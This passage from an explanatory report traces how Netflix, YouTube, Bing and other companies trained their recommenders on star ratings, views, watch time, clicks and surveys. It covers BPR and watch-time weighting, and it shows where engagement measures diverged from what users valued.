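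Finally, a recommender has to put films in order, and a model with a lower RMSE may order them worse. Suppose a member would give film A four stars and film B three. A model that predicts 3.4 for A and 3.6 for B has an RMSE of 0.6 but recommends the wrong film. A model that predicts 5 for A and 4 for B recommends the right one, but the contest would have ranked it lower because its RMSE is 1.0.

Still, Koren and Bell point to evidence that small reductions in RMSE can considerably improve the few recommendations at the top of the list. But the connection is loose, and nobody could assume that members would notice a final reduction of a hundredth of a star.

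### What Netflix put into service

Netflix never used the winning entry, which blended hundreds of models, but it used an earlier result of the contest. In 2007, Koren's team won a smaller prize for an 8.43% improvement, which had taken more than 2,000 hours of work and 107 algorithms. According to Amatriain, Netflix's engineers picked the best two, matrix factorization (RMSE 0.8914) and a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a type of neural network (RMSE 0.8990). A simple blend of the two scored 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, so the other 105 algorithms had added less than a percentage point.

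Netflix's engineers adapted the two models to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as members added them, then put the blend into production. They also tested some of the methods from the final winning entry and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the effort to build them in. By then, Amatriain adds, the company was no longer concentrating on predicting ratings.

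### Factorizing what people watched

During the contest, Koren and Volinsky also worked with Yifan Hu to adapt matrix factorization to data without ratings. Their television recommender, described in the first section, learns a list of factors for each viewer and each show, and weights each error by a confidence that grows with the amount of viewing.

The main difference from the Netflix Prize models is that training covers every pair of viewer and show. If a model were trained only on watched shows, all its targets would be ones, and it could learn to predict 1 for everything. The data covered about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programs, or some 5 billion pairs, far too many to process one by one. Hu and colleagues therefore held the shows' lists fixed and solved for each viewer's best list, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. They then held the viewers' lists fixed and solved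 for the shows, and repeated both steps about ten times. All unwatched shows have the same confidence of 1, so the program can compute most of their contribution once and reuse it for every viewer.

They also adjusted for viewers who had fallen asleep. If a television stayed on one channel, they counted the third show in a row as half a view and the fifth as almost nothing.

To test the model, they trained it on four weeks of viewing and had it rank all shows for each viewer for the following week. They left out shows that the viewer had already watched, because those were too easy to predict. The table gives the average rank of the shows that people then watched, where 0% is the top of the list. The factor models in the table have 100 factors.

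| Method | Average position |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular shows first | 16.5% |
| Factorizing the raw amount of viewing | 13.4% |
| Recommending shows similar to those watched | 10.7% |
| Factorizing watched or not watched | 10.5% |
| Factorizing watched or not watched, with confidence | 8.6% |

Using the amount of viewing as a measure of confidence gave the best results. Treating it as a measure of liking, like a star rating, gave worse results than ignoring it.

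Hu and colleagues acknowledged that this test measures how well a model predicts what people will watch, while a recommender is meant to point people to things they would not have found by themselves. They could not see how to evaluate that without studying users in depth and asking them questions.

### Bayesian personalized ranking

*BPR* (Bayesian personalized ranking), which Rendle and three colleagues first published in 2009, took a different approach to the same kind of data. They objected to training a model to predict 0 for every item a user hasn't chosen, because the model will later have to rank those items. A model flexible enough to fit such data perfectly would give them all the same score, and only the penalty on large values prevents this.

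They trained on pairs instead. If a user has watched film *i* and not film *j*, the method assumes that the user prefers *i* to *j*. It assumes nothing about two films that the user has watched, or about two that the user hasn't. Somebody who has watched 3 films out of 1,000 supplies 3 × 997 = 2,991 pairs. The model, which can again be a matrix factorization, gives each film a score *s* for each user, and training minimizes

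−Σ ln σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + λ‖Θ‖²,

where Θ stands for all the numbers in the model and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the watched film scores 2 and the other one 1, the model gives a probability of σ(1) = 73% that the user prefers the watched film, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way around, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

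Training depends only on the difference between two items' scores. Adding a point to all of a user's scores changes nothing, so the model doesn't have to learn whether the user is a harsh or generous judge. Pairs already in the right order by a wide margin have almost no effect on training, because the size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). There are far too many pairs to go through, so the program picks them at random.

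This loss is a smooth version of the number of pairs the model puts in the wrong order. It is closer to a recommender's task than RMSE is, but it penalizes a mistake near the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, where people look.

The reward models that developers later used to train language models have a loss of the same form, −ln σ(*s* of the preferred reply − *s* of the rejected reply). Both losses are versions of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that these developers borrowed the method from the recommender industry.

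A person who compares two replies has read both of them, but in Bayesian personalized ranking, the user may never have heard of film *j* and might love it. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unchosen items include both things the user doesn't want and things the user may want later. The same loss can be used with either kind of pair, so choosing it didn't commit anybody to learning from behavior or from deliberate judgments.

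### From stars to plays

Netflix began streaming in 2007, a year after it announced the prize. Streaming let it see whether a member had watched something without waiting for a rating. By 2015, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, it recorded what each member watched, when, on what device and how intensively, where on the site they found the video, and which recommendations they saw but didn't play.

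Predicted stars became one input among several. Amatriain explains this with a simple ranking formula,

score = *w*₁ × popularity + *w*₂ × predicted rating + *b*,

in which a learning algorithm sets the weights from past data. Suppose a documentary has a popularity of 0.2 and a predicted rating of 4.8 for some member, and a comedy has 0.9 and 3.4. With both weights at 1, the documentary wins by 5.0 to 4.3. If members mostly play popular titles, the algorithm will learn a larger weight for popularity. At *w*₁ = 3, the comedy wins by 6.1 to 5.4, although the model still predicts that the member would give it fewer stars. The formula includes a prediction of the member's judgment, but what people played determines how much that prediction counts.

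Amatriain presents this as a very basic starting point. Netflix added many more inputs, and some of them greatly improved the ranking. By 2015 it had separate algorithms for different parts of the page. The one for the "Continue Watching" row used how long ago a member had stopped watching a video, at what point they had stopped, and what they had watched since to estimate whether they meant to finish it. The predicted star rating still appeared next to each title, along with the synopsis and any awards, to help members decide.

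Netflix also changed how it measured success. Biddle recalls that the goal of personalization was always to keep subscribers, but retention took years to move, so the company used the percentage of new members who rated at least 50 films in their first two months. Netflix reasoned that people would keep rating only if they liked the recommendations they got in return. Because this proxy counted ratings regardless of how many stars members gave, it measured their behavior rather than their opinions of the films.

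Netflix could also easily raise the percentage without improving its recommendations, by making its Ratings Wizard page more appealing. Members used this page to rate one film after another while they waited for their DVDs, and Biddle calls it critical in raising the percentage. The percentage grew for years, then dipped in 2011. By then most members were streaming, and Netflix no longer needed as many ratings.

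Netflix then judged new algorithms by the long A/B tests described in the first section, which compared hours of viewing and cancellations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because members can cancel at any time, maximizing revenue is nearly the same as maximizing the value members get from the service. This argument is more plausible for a monthly subscription than for a page of advertisements, though people also keep subscriptions out of habit.

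They trusted these tests more than anybody's opinion. In one example, they show two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. The first list, which relied more on popularity, won the A/B test, although people tend to think the second is better because it looks more relevant and includes the original version of the series. In another example, one of the two executives couldn't tell which of their own two personalized rankings was better.

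Counting hours viewed gave far too much credit to long series, because a film occupies a member for one evening but a series with sixty episodes may last for weeks. Counting different titles probably favored films too much. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list the right balance as an open problem.

### Thumbs instead of stars

In April 2017, Netflix replaced the stars on its streaming service with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In the report's terms, it exchanged a deliberate judgment for a one-tap reaction. According to *Variety*, Todd Yellin, the vice president of product, explained to journalists that March that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Netflix had made ratings less important, Yellin said, "because the implicit signal of your behavior is more important."

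Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gives a different reason. Many members had misunderstood what the stars were for. On shopping and review sites, people rate things for other customers, and the site shows the average rating. On Netflix, the stars next to a title were a personal prediction, and a member's own rating served mainly to improve that member's recommendations. Members who gave a documentary five stars because they thought it was worthy might well have been unknowingly telling Netflix to recommend more like it. People understood that thumbs were for teaching the system about their taste. In a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars.

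Netflix also replaced the predicted stars with a "% Match" score, which it said was based solely on the member's viewing habits and behavior. However, it kept using the old star ratings for recommendations, and its help pages list thumbs among the signals its algorithms learn from, along with the titles members start and finish. Netflix also wanted three times as many ratings from members, which suggests that it still found them useful.

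### Were the stars worse, or was viewing data free?

Yellin's comparison shows that stars were a poor guide to what people would watch, but not that they were a poor guide to what people would be glad to have watched. A tired member may choose a comedy on four evenings out of five and still value the service for the documentary on the fifth. Records of past plays have an obvious advantage over any kind of rating for predicting the next play. The test that *Variety* reported doesn't show whether they are also better for keeping subscribers, because it compared only the number of ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix found much better ways to help members than focusing *only* on titles with high predicted ratings. That compares stars alone with stars plus everything else, so it is little evidence on whether viewing records are better than stars.

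The timing suggests that the new viewing data mattered more than the flaws in ratings. Amatriain notes that researchers already knew ratings were noisy, yet Netflix had relied on them for years and offered a million dollars for predicting them better. Netflix also had plenty of ratings. *Variety* reports more than 10 billion, with over half of all members having rated more than 50 titles. Netflix had some behavioral data in the DVD years, including the films that members added to their queues, but adding a film to a queue shows only that somebody meant to watch it someday. Streaming gave the company a record of actual viewing at almost no extra cost, and viewing was also closer to its new problem of helping people find something to play within a minute or so.

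In 2012, Netflix likewise named the launch of streaming as a reason for its change of focus, in an explanation quoted in the blog post *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*. Noisy star ratings and members' confusion about them no doubt made the change easier. But the ratings had the same faults in 2006, when Netflix had no better data to train on.

DVD-era Netflix is therefore an exception to the claim that web companies trained their recommenders mainly on behavior. It built its recommender on star ratings while it couldn't see what people watched, and switched to predicting viewing after it could. That switch is evidence that web companies had practical reasons for training on behavior.

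## YouTube: from counting views to predicting watch time

In early 2011, YouTube used a machine-learning system to choose recommendations that would maximize video views. Views rose, which pleased the company because it measured its success by them. About a year later, YouTube deliberately reduced its view count by about a fifth to pursue *watch time*, the time people spend watching. The company said the change corrected problems caused by optimizing for clicks, which was partly true.

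### What maximizing views did

Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director who took over search and recommendations in 2011, used the same example with several journalists to explain the problem with counting views. A user wants to see a boxing match. The top video has a thumbnail of a knockout punch but shows somebody talking about the fight, so the user gives up within a minute and tries another. In one session Goodrow described to Tandon in an interview for the magazine *Businessworld*, the user clicked on four videos before reaching the fight, which produced five views where a good recommendation would have produced one. A system that maximized views would therefore tend to recommend such misleading videos.

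Uploaders had noticed that they could profit from YouTube's use of views as a target. In an interview with Goodrow, WNYC Studios discussed the "reply girls", who posted responses to popular videos and copied the originals' tags so that YouTube would suggest their own videos alongside. Thumbnails showing cleavage drew clicks regardless of what the videos contained. Yahoo's editors had kept such material off their page, but anybody could upload a video to YouTube and earn advertising money from its views.

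### The change of 2012

Accounts differ on when YouTube switched from views to watch time, because it did so in steps. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives March 15, 2012, for both search and recommendations. YouTube also mentioned both when it explained the change to video makers that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. In a later post, quoted by Adweek, YouTube specified that it had changed its suggested videos in March and had now "started adjusting" search. Recommendations therefore changed first, and search followed some time after August.

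Goodrow defended the new measure by arguing that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more value from it. He told WNYC that the old system was like a camera shop that recommends whatever most customers buy, and the new one was like a shop whose customers report afterward how much they liked the camera. The comparison is generous to watch time, because the second shop surveys its customers, while a viewer who stays for ten minutes hasn't reported anything.

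Watch time also had a commercial advantage, according to Business Insider, because the longer people watch, the more advertisements YouTube can show them. Since the measure suited the business as well as the viewer, its adoption is weak evidence that YouTube put satisfaction ahead of revenue.

Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow recalled swinging between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people as before were visiting and that they were watching for longer. He told Tandon that the increase in watch time was the second largest YouTube had seen, and that most of the misleading videos began to disappear. Some of their makers called to complain. Goodrow said one had quit his job to make such videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

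In the August post, YouTube said people watched over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. Business Insider's source put the figure above 500 million hours a day by mid-2015, and the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cristos Goodrow* later put it at over a billion hours a day. Better recommendations may have contributed a good deal to this growth, but so did phones. In 2015, the hours people spent watching on mobile devices doubled in a year.

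The August post also said that YouTube wanted its suggestions to increase viewing over the rest of the visit, including the videos after the next one. It warned creators against shortening their videos to raise the completion rate, and against padding them to collect more minutes, since viewers would leave.

### The 2016 recommender

By 2016, YouTube had more than a billion users and millions of videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube chose which ones to recommend, using two neural networks, one after the other.

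The first network performs *candidate generation*, which reduces the millions of videos to a few hundred. In the published experiments, it looked at up to 50 videos that the user had recently watched and 50 recent searches. It represented each video or search term by a list of 256 numbers and averaged these lists. It then added facts such as the user's region and device, and computed a single list *u* for that user at that moment. Every video *i* has a list *v*ᵢ of the same length, and the predicted probability that the user watches video *i* next is

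*P*(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ·*u*) / Σ exp(*v*ⱼ·*u*),

where the sum runs over all videos *j*. The product *v*·*u* works as it did in Netflix's matrix factorization, and YouTube's previous recommender was a matrix factorization too. But the network computes *u* afresh from what the user has just been doing. Summing over millions of videos for every training example would take too long, so the engineers compared each video that a user watched with a few thousand randomly sampled ones.

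Covington and colleagues call predicting the next video a *surrogate problem*, because it isn't quite the same as recommending a good one. Their other example is the idea behind the Netflix Prize, that accurate rating predictions make good film recommendations. If a user has just searched for "taylor swift", the most accurate prediction of the next video is whatever tops the search results, but a homepage that repeats the user's last search page performed very badly. The engineers had to remove the order of recent searches from the model's input to prevent this. They found that the choice of surrogate problem mattered a great deal in A/B tests and was very hard to assess on old data.

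YouTube's engineers also tried to limit the feedback loop that Netflix had described. They trained the model on every viewing of a YouTube video, even on other websites, because a model trained only on its own recommendations would rarely have recommended new videos. Each user contributed the same number of examples, which kept a small group of very active viewers from dominating the training.

The second network does the *ranking*. Because only a few hundred videos are left, it can use hundreds of facts about each one, such as how many videos the user has watched from the same channel and when the user last watched something on the topic. If YouTube recently recommended a video and the user ignored it, the video drops down the list. The engineers kept adjusting the final score in response to A/B tests, but it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per *impression*, which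 is one display of a video's thumbnail to a user.

### How a click model can predict minutes

To predict watch time, Covington and colleagues modified logistic regression, the method that Google used to predict clicks on ads. Each training example is an impression that the user either clicked or ignored. An ignored impression counts once, as usual, but a clicked one counts once for every second the user watched.

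Suppose a group of similar impressions has *N* members, of which users clicked *k*, and that users watched for *T*ᵢ seconds after click *i*. If the model assigns the same probability *p* to all of them, its loss is

−(Σ*T*ᵢ) log *p* − (*N* − *k*) log(1 − *p*).

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when Σ*T*ᵢ/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives the odds,

*p*/(1 − *p*) = Σ*T*ᵢ/(*N* − *k*).

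Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by *N* gives odds of E[*T*]/(1 − *P*). Here E[*T*] is the average watch time per impression, with ignored impressions counted as zero, and *P* = *k*/*N* is the click-through rate. When *P* is small, the odds are about E[*T*](1 + *P*), the form that appears in the paper, and close to E[*T*] itself. A logistic model computes a number *x* and converts it to a probability whose odds are exp(*x*), so the engineers used exp(*x*) as the predicted watch time when serving recommendations.

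Here are two invented videos with 1,000 impressions each:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 100 |
| Average watch time per click | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Click-through rate | 5% | 10% |
| Total watch time | 6,000 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Watch time per impression | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Learned odds | 6,000/950 = 6.3 | 2,000/900 = 2.2 |

A model that predicts clicks ranks B first, while the weighted model ranks A first by a wide margin. The odds overestimate the true watch time by about 5% for A and 11% for B, which doesn't change the order.

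The approximation gets worse as click rates rise. If a third video got 500 clicks from 1,000 impressions and people watched for only 10 seconds each, its true average would be 5 seconds per impression, but its odds would be 5,000/500 = 10. It would rank above A, which people watch for longer, so at high click rates the error favors the kind of video YouTube was trying to get rid of. Covington and colleagues said that click rates on YouTube were small enough for the method to work. *CREAD* (2024), a paper on watch-time prediction for short videos, points out that the method breaks down altogether on apps that play every video automatically. These apps have no ignored impressions, so the denominator, *N* − *k*, is zero.

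To test the weighting, the engineers took pairs of videos from the same page, one clicked and one ignored. If a model scored the ignored video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. Giving all examples equal weight raised the share of mispredicted watch time by 4.1%, which they called dramatic but unsurprising. It is unsurprising because the test uses the same measure that the weighted model learns from. The result confirms that the method works as intended, but showing whether viewers were happier with the result would require other evidence.

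### Why YouTube trained on watches

YouTube had surveys and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to learn from, but Covington and colleagues trained candidate generation on watches instead, counting a completed video as a positive example. They explained that there was "orders of magnitude more implicit user history available", which let them make recommendations "deep in the tail where explicit feedback is extremely sparse". The tail is made up of the many videos that few people watch. For a video with 2,000 views, YouTube has 2,000 records of who watched it but, at Kuaishou's response rate, would probably have no survey answers.

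Covington and colleagues use viewing data rather than survey answers because there is more of it. They don't claim that it is better evidence of satisfaction. They say they rarely learn whether users were satisfied, and they call their signals "noisy". For ranking, they compare watch time only with clicks. They say that ranking by click-through rate promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish, and that watch time better captures engagement. Yahoo's researchers had made a similar case for time spent on articles.

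YouTube's engineers had both explicit feedback and behavioral data, and they said they chose to train on behavior because there was more of it. This is better evidence than Netflix's change of direction that web companies had practical reasons to train on behavior, because Netflix gave more than one explanation for its change.

### What watch time still rewards

Watch time gives little credit to a video that people abandon after ten seconds, which fixed the fault in Goodrow's boxing example. But it is still a proxy, and it can favor a long video over a more useful short one. A 30-second clip that shows exactly how to reset a boiler gets at most 30 seconds per view, while a rambling 20-minute video on the same subject gets 120 seconds from a viewer who gives up after two minutes.

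YouTube said in 2012 that longer videos don't necessarily gain from a focus on watch time, because it is harder to hold people's attention, but data from the video app Kuaishou suggest that length does help. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found in more than 20 billion records that watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the app's impressions gradually shifted toward longer videos, which the researchers attribute to the goal of maximizing watch time. They had no comparison group without that goal, and uploaders may have been making longer videos anyway. Still, the shift is in the direction one would expect, and they note that YouTube's weighting can add to it, since long videos tend to get more weight in training.

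Their remedy is to compare like with like:

1. Sort the videos into groups of similar length.
2. Convert each watch time into a rank within its group. Watching 25 seconds of a 30-second video might beat 80% of viewings in its group, and watching a minute of a ten-minute video might beat only 20%.
3. Train one model to predict these ranks, so that long videos no longer dominate.
4. To recommend, convert the predicted rank back into seconds for a video of that length.

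Kuaishou deployed this method after live tests in which people watched more. Because of the last step, long videos still get credit for their length. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regard the extra time people spend on longer videos as a natural effect that a prediction should include. They corrected the model's errors and kept watch time as the goal. *DADF* (2026) lists several later methods that adjust for length in other ways, including one that tries to estimate how long people would have watched if the video had not ended. It also notes that watch time is still a widely used signal of engagement.

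Adjusting watch time for video length does not address compulsive viewing. In its 2021 account, YouTube concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". Goodrow, who wrote it, admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, an evening that would count as a success if measured by watch time.

According to the same account, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages in 2015, three years after the change, and began to demote them. Demoting them raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. YouTube gives no further details of the test, but if the figure is right, ranking videos by their expected watch time did not maximize total watch time over that period. Google's studies of ads blindness had found a similar gap between short-term and long-term results. The goal in YouTube's 2012 post was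 already wider than the watch time of one video, since it included viewing over the rest of the visit, but the effect of demoting tabloid videos took longer than a visit to appear.

### Surveys and several targets at once

YouTube's main remedy was to use surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and to explain very low or high ratings. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as *valued watchtime*. For viewers who don't answer, YouTube uses the model mentioned in the first section to predict their responses, and it keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

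According to a company spokeswoman cited in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Covington and colleagues published a ranking model based on watch time the same year and do not mention satisfaction as a target. Their paper may describe the system just before the change.

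Bergen and Shaw also learned from people inside the company that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than hold people's attention, but YouTube hadn't decided how to calculate it. According to their sources, the metrics influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations.

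Surveys were of limited use for catching false or harmful videos, because the people who answer them chose to watch. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers also organize campaigns of dislikes and bad survey answers against videos they object to. YouTube turned to paid evaluators to catch false or harmful videos that their viewers enjoy.

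Engineers then had to combine the signals. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking model that predicts several responses separately. The paper classes clicks and watching as "engagement", and likes, dismissals and ratings as "satisfaction", so the second category mixes one-tap reactions with deliberate judgments. Each prediction uses its own blend of several small shared subnetworks, because information that helps predict a click may be of little use for predicting a like. Another small network estimates how much a video's position on the page affects the response, so that a prominent position doesn't inflate the main model's estimate of how good the video is.

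The system multiplies the predictions together, with weights that the engineers set by hand. One simple rule of this kind would be

score = *W*^*a* × *S*^*b*,

where *W* is the predicted watch time and *S* the predicted chance that the viewer will be satisfied. Suppose one video has *W* = 6 minutes and *S* = 0.5, and another has 4 minutes and 0.7. With *a* = *b* = 1, the first wins by 3.0 to 2.8. With *b* = 2, the second wins by 1.96 to 1.5. Zhao and colleagues tuned the weights for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction, but no log can show how many minutes of viewing a like is worth. Somebody at YouTube has to decide.

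They relied mainly on behavior for much the same reason as their predecessors. They wrote that one could ask users directly how useful a recommendation was, but that such feedback "can hardly scale up" because of its cost.

### How YouTube describes its targets now

In 2026, YouTube says on its *Recommendations* page that it aims for "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences". According to its help pages, it uses signals such as searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and the "Not interested" button, and surveys help it understand satisfaction. Click-through rate and watch time still matter, but Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by Search Engine Journal in 2025, said the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

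These descriptions list the signals but not their weights or which ones are training targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a video that people rate highly would outrank one that only keeps them watching. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*, YouTube now also asks some viewers whether a video feels like low-quality AI output, but it has not explained what it will do with the answers.

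## Where engagement measures misled, and the human judgments companies kept

Clicks on YouTube's boxing videos were misleading because viewers couldn't tell what a video contained until they clicked. A link's position on the page can also make clicks misleading, and minutes watched and return visits have other faults. Researchers have measured several of these faults by comparing what people did with what they said they wanted. Some companies that trained their systems on behavior made the same comparison, and a few used people's answers to rank content.

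### Trust in the top result

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. The first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google to rank the best result first.

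To find out which, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their descriptions looked. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

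| Order on the page | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Both relevance and position affected which result the students chose. When the judges preferred the second result, the students still chose the first in 15 cases out of 24. Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias*. The counts are small, but *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account, reports that the effect was statistically significant in both groups.

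Clicks also depended on what else was on the page. With the results in reverse order, the students clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower, with an average rank of 2.45 instead of 2.10. People click on the best result they notice, so a click doesn't show that a page is good.

A click may still show that the page looked better than another one. People mostly read search results from the top down, so a person who clicks on the third result has probably seen the second and passed it over. The researchers therefore assumed that users prefer a clicked result to any unclicked result above it. Clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 give three comparisons: 3 over 2, 5 over 2, and 5 over 4. They give none about results 6 and 7, which the user may never have looked at. Bayesian personalized ranking, by contrast, assumes that users prefer a chosen item to every unchosen one.

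In the first group of students, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, and random guessing would have scored 50%. Swapping or reversing the results made no significant difference. Another rule, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, scored 84.1%, but much of that score came from repeating Google's own order. The rule would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the first result without reading it.

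Clicks are therefore a poor measure of how good a result is but a fairly good measure of which results are better than others, at least for students looking up facts. Such searches have a right answer, so what people click on can differ only a little from what they value. The two can differ much more in a news feed. The judges also ranked the results instead of grading them, because earlier research had found that people make relative judgments more reliably.

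### Curiosity and reading time

A clickbait headline attracts clicks by leaving out information that people need to decide whether to click. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explain that because clickbait got many clicks, Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see first, showed it to more people and placed it higher. But in a survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

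The survey identified a problem, but Facebook didn't train on the answers. It adjusted the ranking to consider whether people who clicked on a story stayed away to read it or came straight back, and how many of them liked or commented on it.

*Dwell time* is the time people spend on a page after clicking. Search engineers often counted a click as satisfied only if the user stayed for at least 30 seconds, a rule that Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) examine in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. In one of their examples, a searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms and was dissatisfied. In another, a searcher who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page. Kim and colleagues therefore modeled how long satisfied and dissatisfied users stay on different kinds of pages. Joachims and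 colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate relevance, though others had found that it tracked interest in news stories.

Yahoo's engineers had to compare dwell time, the time people spent on an item, across formats and devices. In *Beyond Clicks*, Yi, Hong and colleagues (2014) took the logarithm of each dwell time, measured how many standard deviations it was from the average for that format and device, and converted the result into an equivalent time for an article. Suppose people typically spend 80 seconds on a slideshow and 40 on an article, and one standard deviation is a doubling in both cases. A 160-second visit to a slideshow then counts as 80 seconds on an article. Without this step, a system that rewarded dwell time would have favored slideshows, much as Kuaishou's watch-time model favored long videos.

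Yi and colleagues then trained ranking models with dwell time as the target, or with clicks weighted by dwell time, and found that both worked better than plain clicks. Yahoo's advertising researchers also corrected clicks with a second behavioral signal, the time people spent on a page. In *Improving Post-Click User Engagement on Native Ads via Survival Analysis*, Barbieri, Silvestri and Lalmas predicted how long people would stay on an advertiser's page and used the prediction to rank ads.

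People don't always watch longer because they are enjoying a video. In *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, Park, Naaman and Berger (2016) found that people watched a larger share of a video's length when it had more likes per view, but also when it had more negative comments. The second association was small, about 2 percentage points of the video's length for each standard deviation of negativity. The researchers could not tell what caused it, but they suggest that videos that make people angry or anxious may also hold their attention.

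### Bing's bug and effects that arrive late

Dwell time is available within minutes, but a dissatisfied user may take months to leave a service. Until then, the metrics can look excellent, as they did during the ranking bug at Bing mentioned earlier. According to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, the bug gave users in one experiment very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results.

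Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a team that judged experiments by queries and revenue would have kept the bug. Kohavi and colleagues worked out what to measure instead by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The number of users can't serve as a measure in an A/B test, because the design fixes how many are in each group. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, since a user who stops after one query may have found the answer or given up. Microsoft instead made sessions per user a key part of its measure for judging experiments at Bing, on the theory that satisfied users come back more often. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity.

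Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that raises the average to 2.2 queries per session increases the total to 22. A better ranking might lower the average to 1.8 but raise sessions to 10.5, for a total of 18.9 queries. A company that counts queries instead of sessions would therefore rate the bug above the better ranking.

This replaced one behavioral launch metric with another. Kohavi and colleagues argue that the bug would eventually have driven people away, much as a shop that raises its prices gradually loses customers, but they didn't measure this. The argument is convincing, and Google's studies of users learning to ignore ads are direct evidence of a similar effect.

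Return visits are harder to use as a training target, because nobody can tell which of many recommendations caused them. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) adapt RLHF to this problem in *PrefRec*. A "teacher" compares two histories of a user's activity and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active, and a reward model learns from these choices to score individual recommendations. Although the method is modeled on learning from human judgment, the teacher can be a simple program, and the training target is still engagement.

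### Habit and the user with two minds

People also come back out of habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who could set limits on their own future screen time cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% without being paid to. Others were paid to use the apps less for a few weeks and kept using them less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if the use was partly habitual. The researchers' economic model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, an estimate that, unlike the 16%, depends on the model's assumptions.

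Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use an imaginary user with two minds to show how measuring engagement can mislead a company. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item whenever it is tempting. System 2 considers whether the time would be better spent elsewhere. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but once the user is inside, it can leave only when System 1 isn't tempted.

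In a simplified version with invented numbers, a person gets 1 unit of value from each of the first ten videos in a sitting and nothing from any after that. Each video also takes half a unit of time. After the tenth, each next video is still tempting enough to watch with probability *p*, so the person watches *p*/(1 − *p*) extra videos on average.

| Temptation *p* | Videos watched | Value minus cost |
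|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −4.5 |

If the company raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, viewing rises by 73% and the user loses nearly all the net benefit. At 0.95, System 2 prefers not to open the app, and viewing falls to zero. A company that tracked retention would notice only this drop to zero, because the user keeps coming back as long as the net benefit is even slightly positive.

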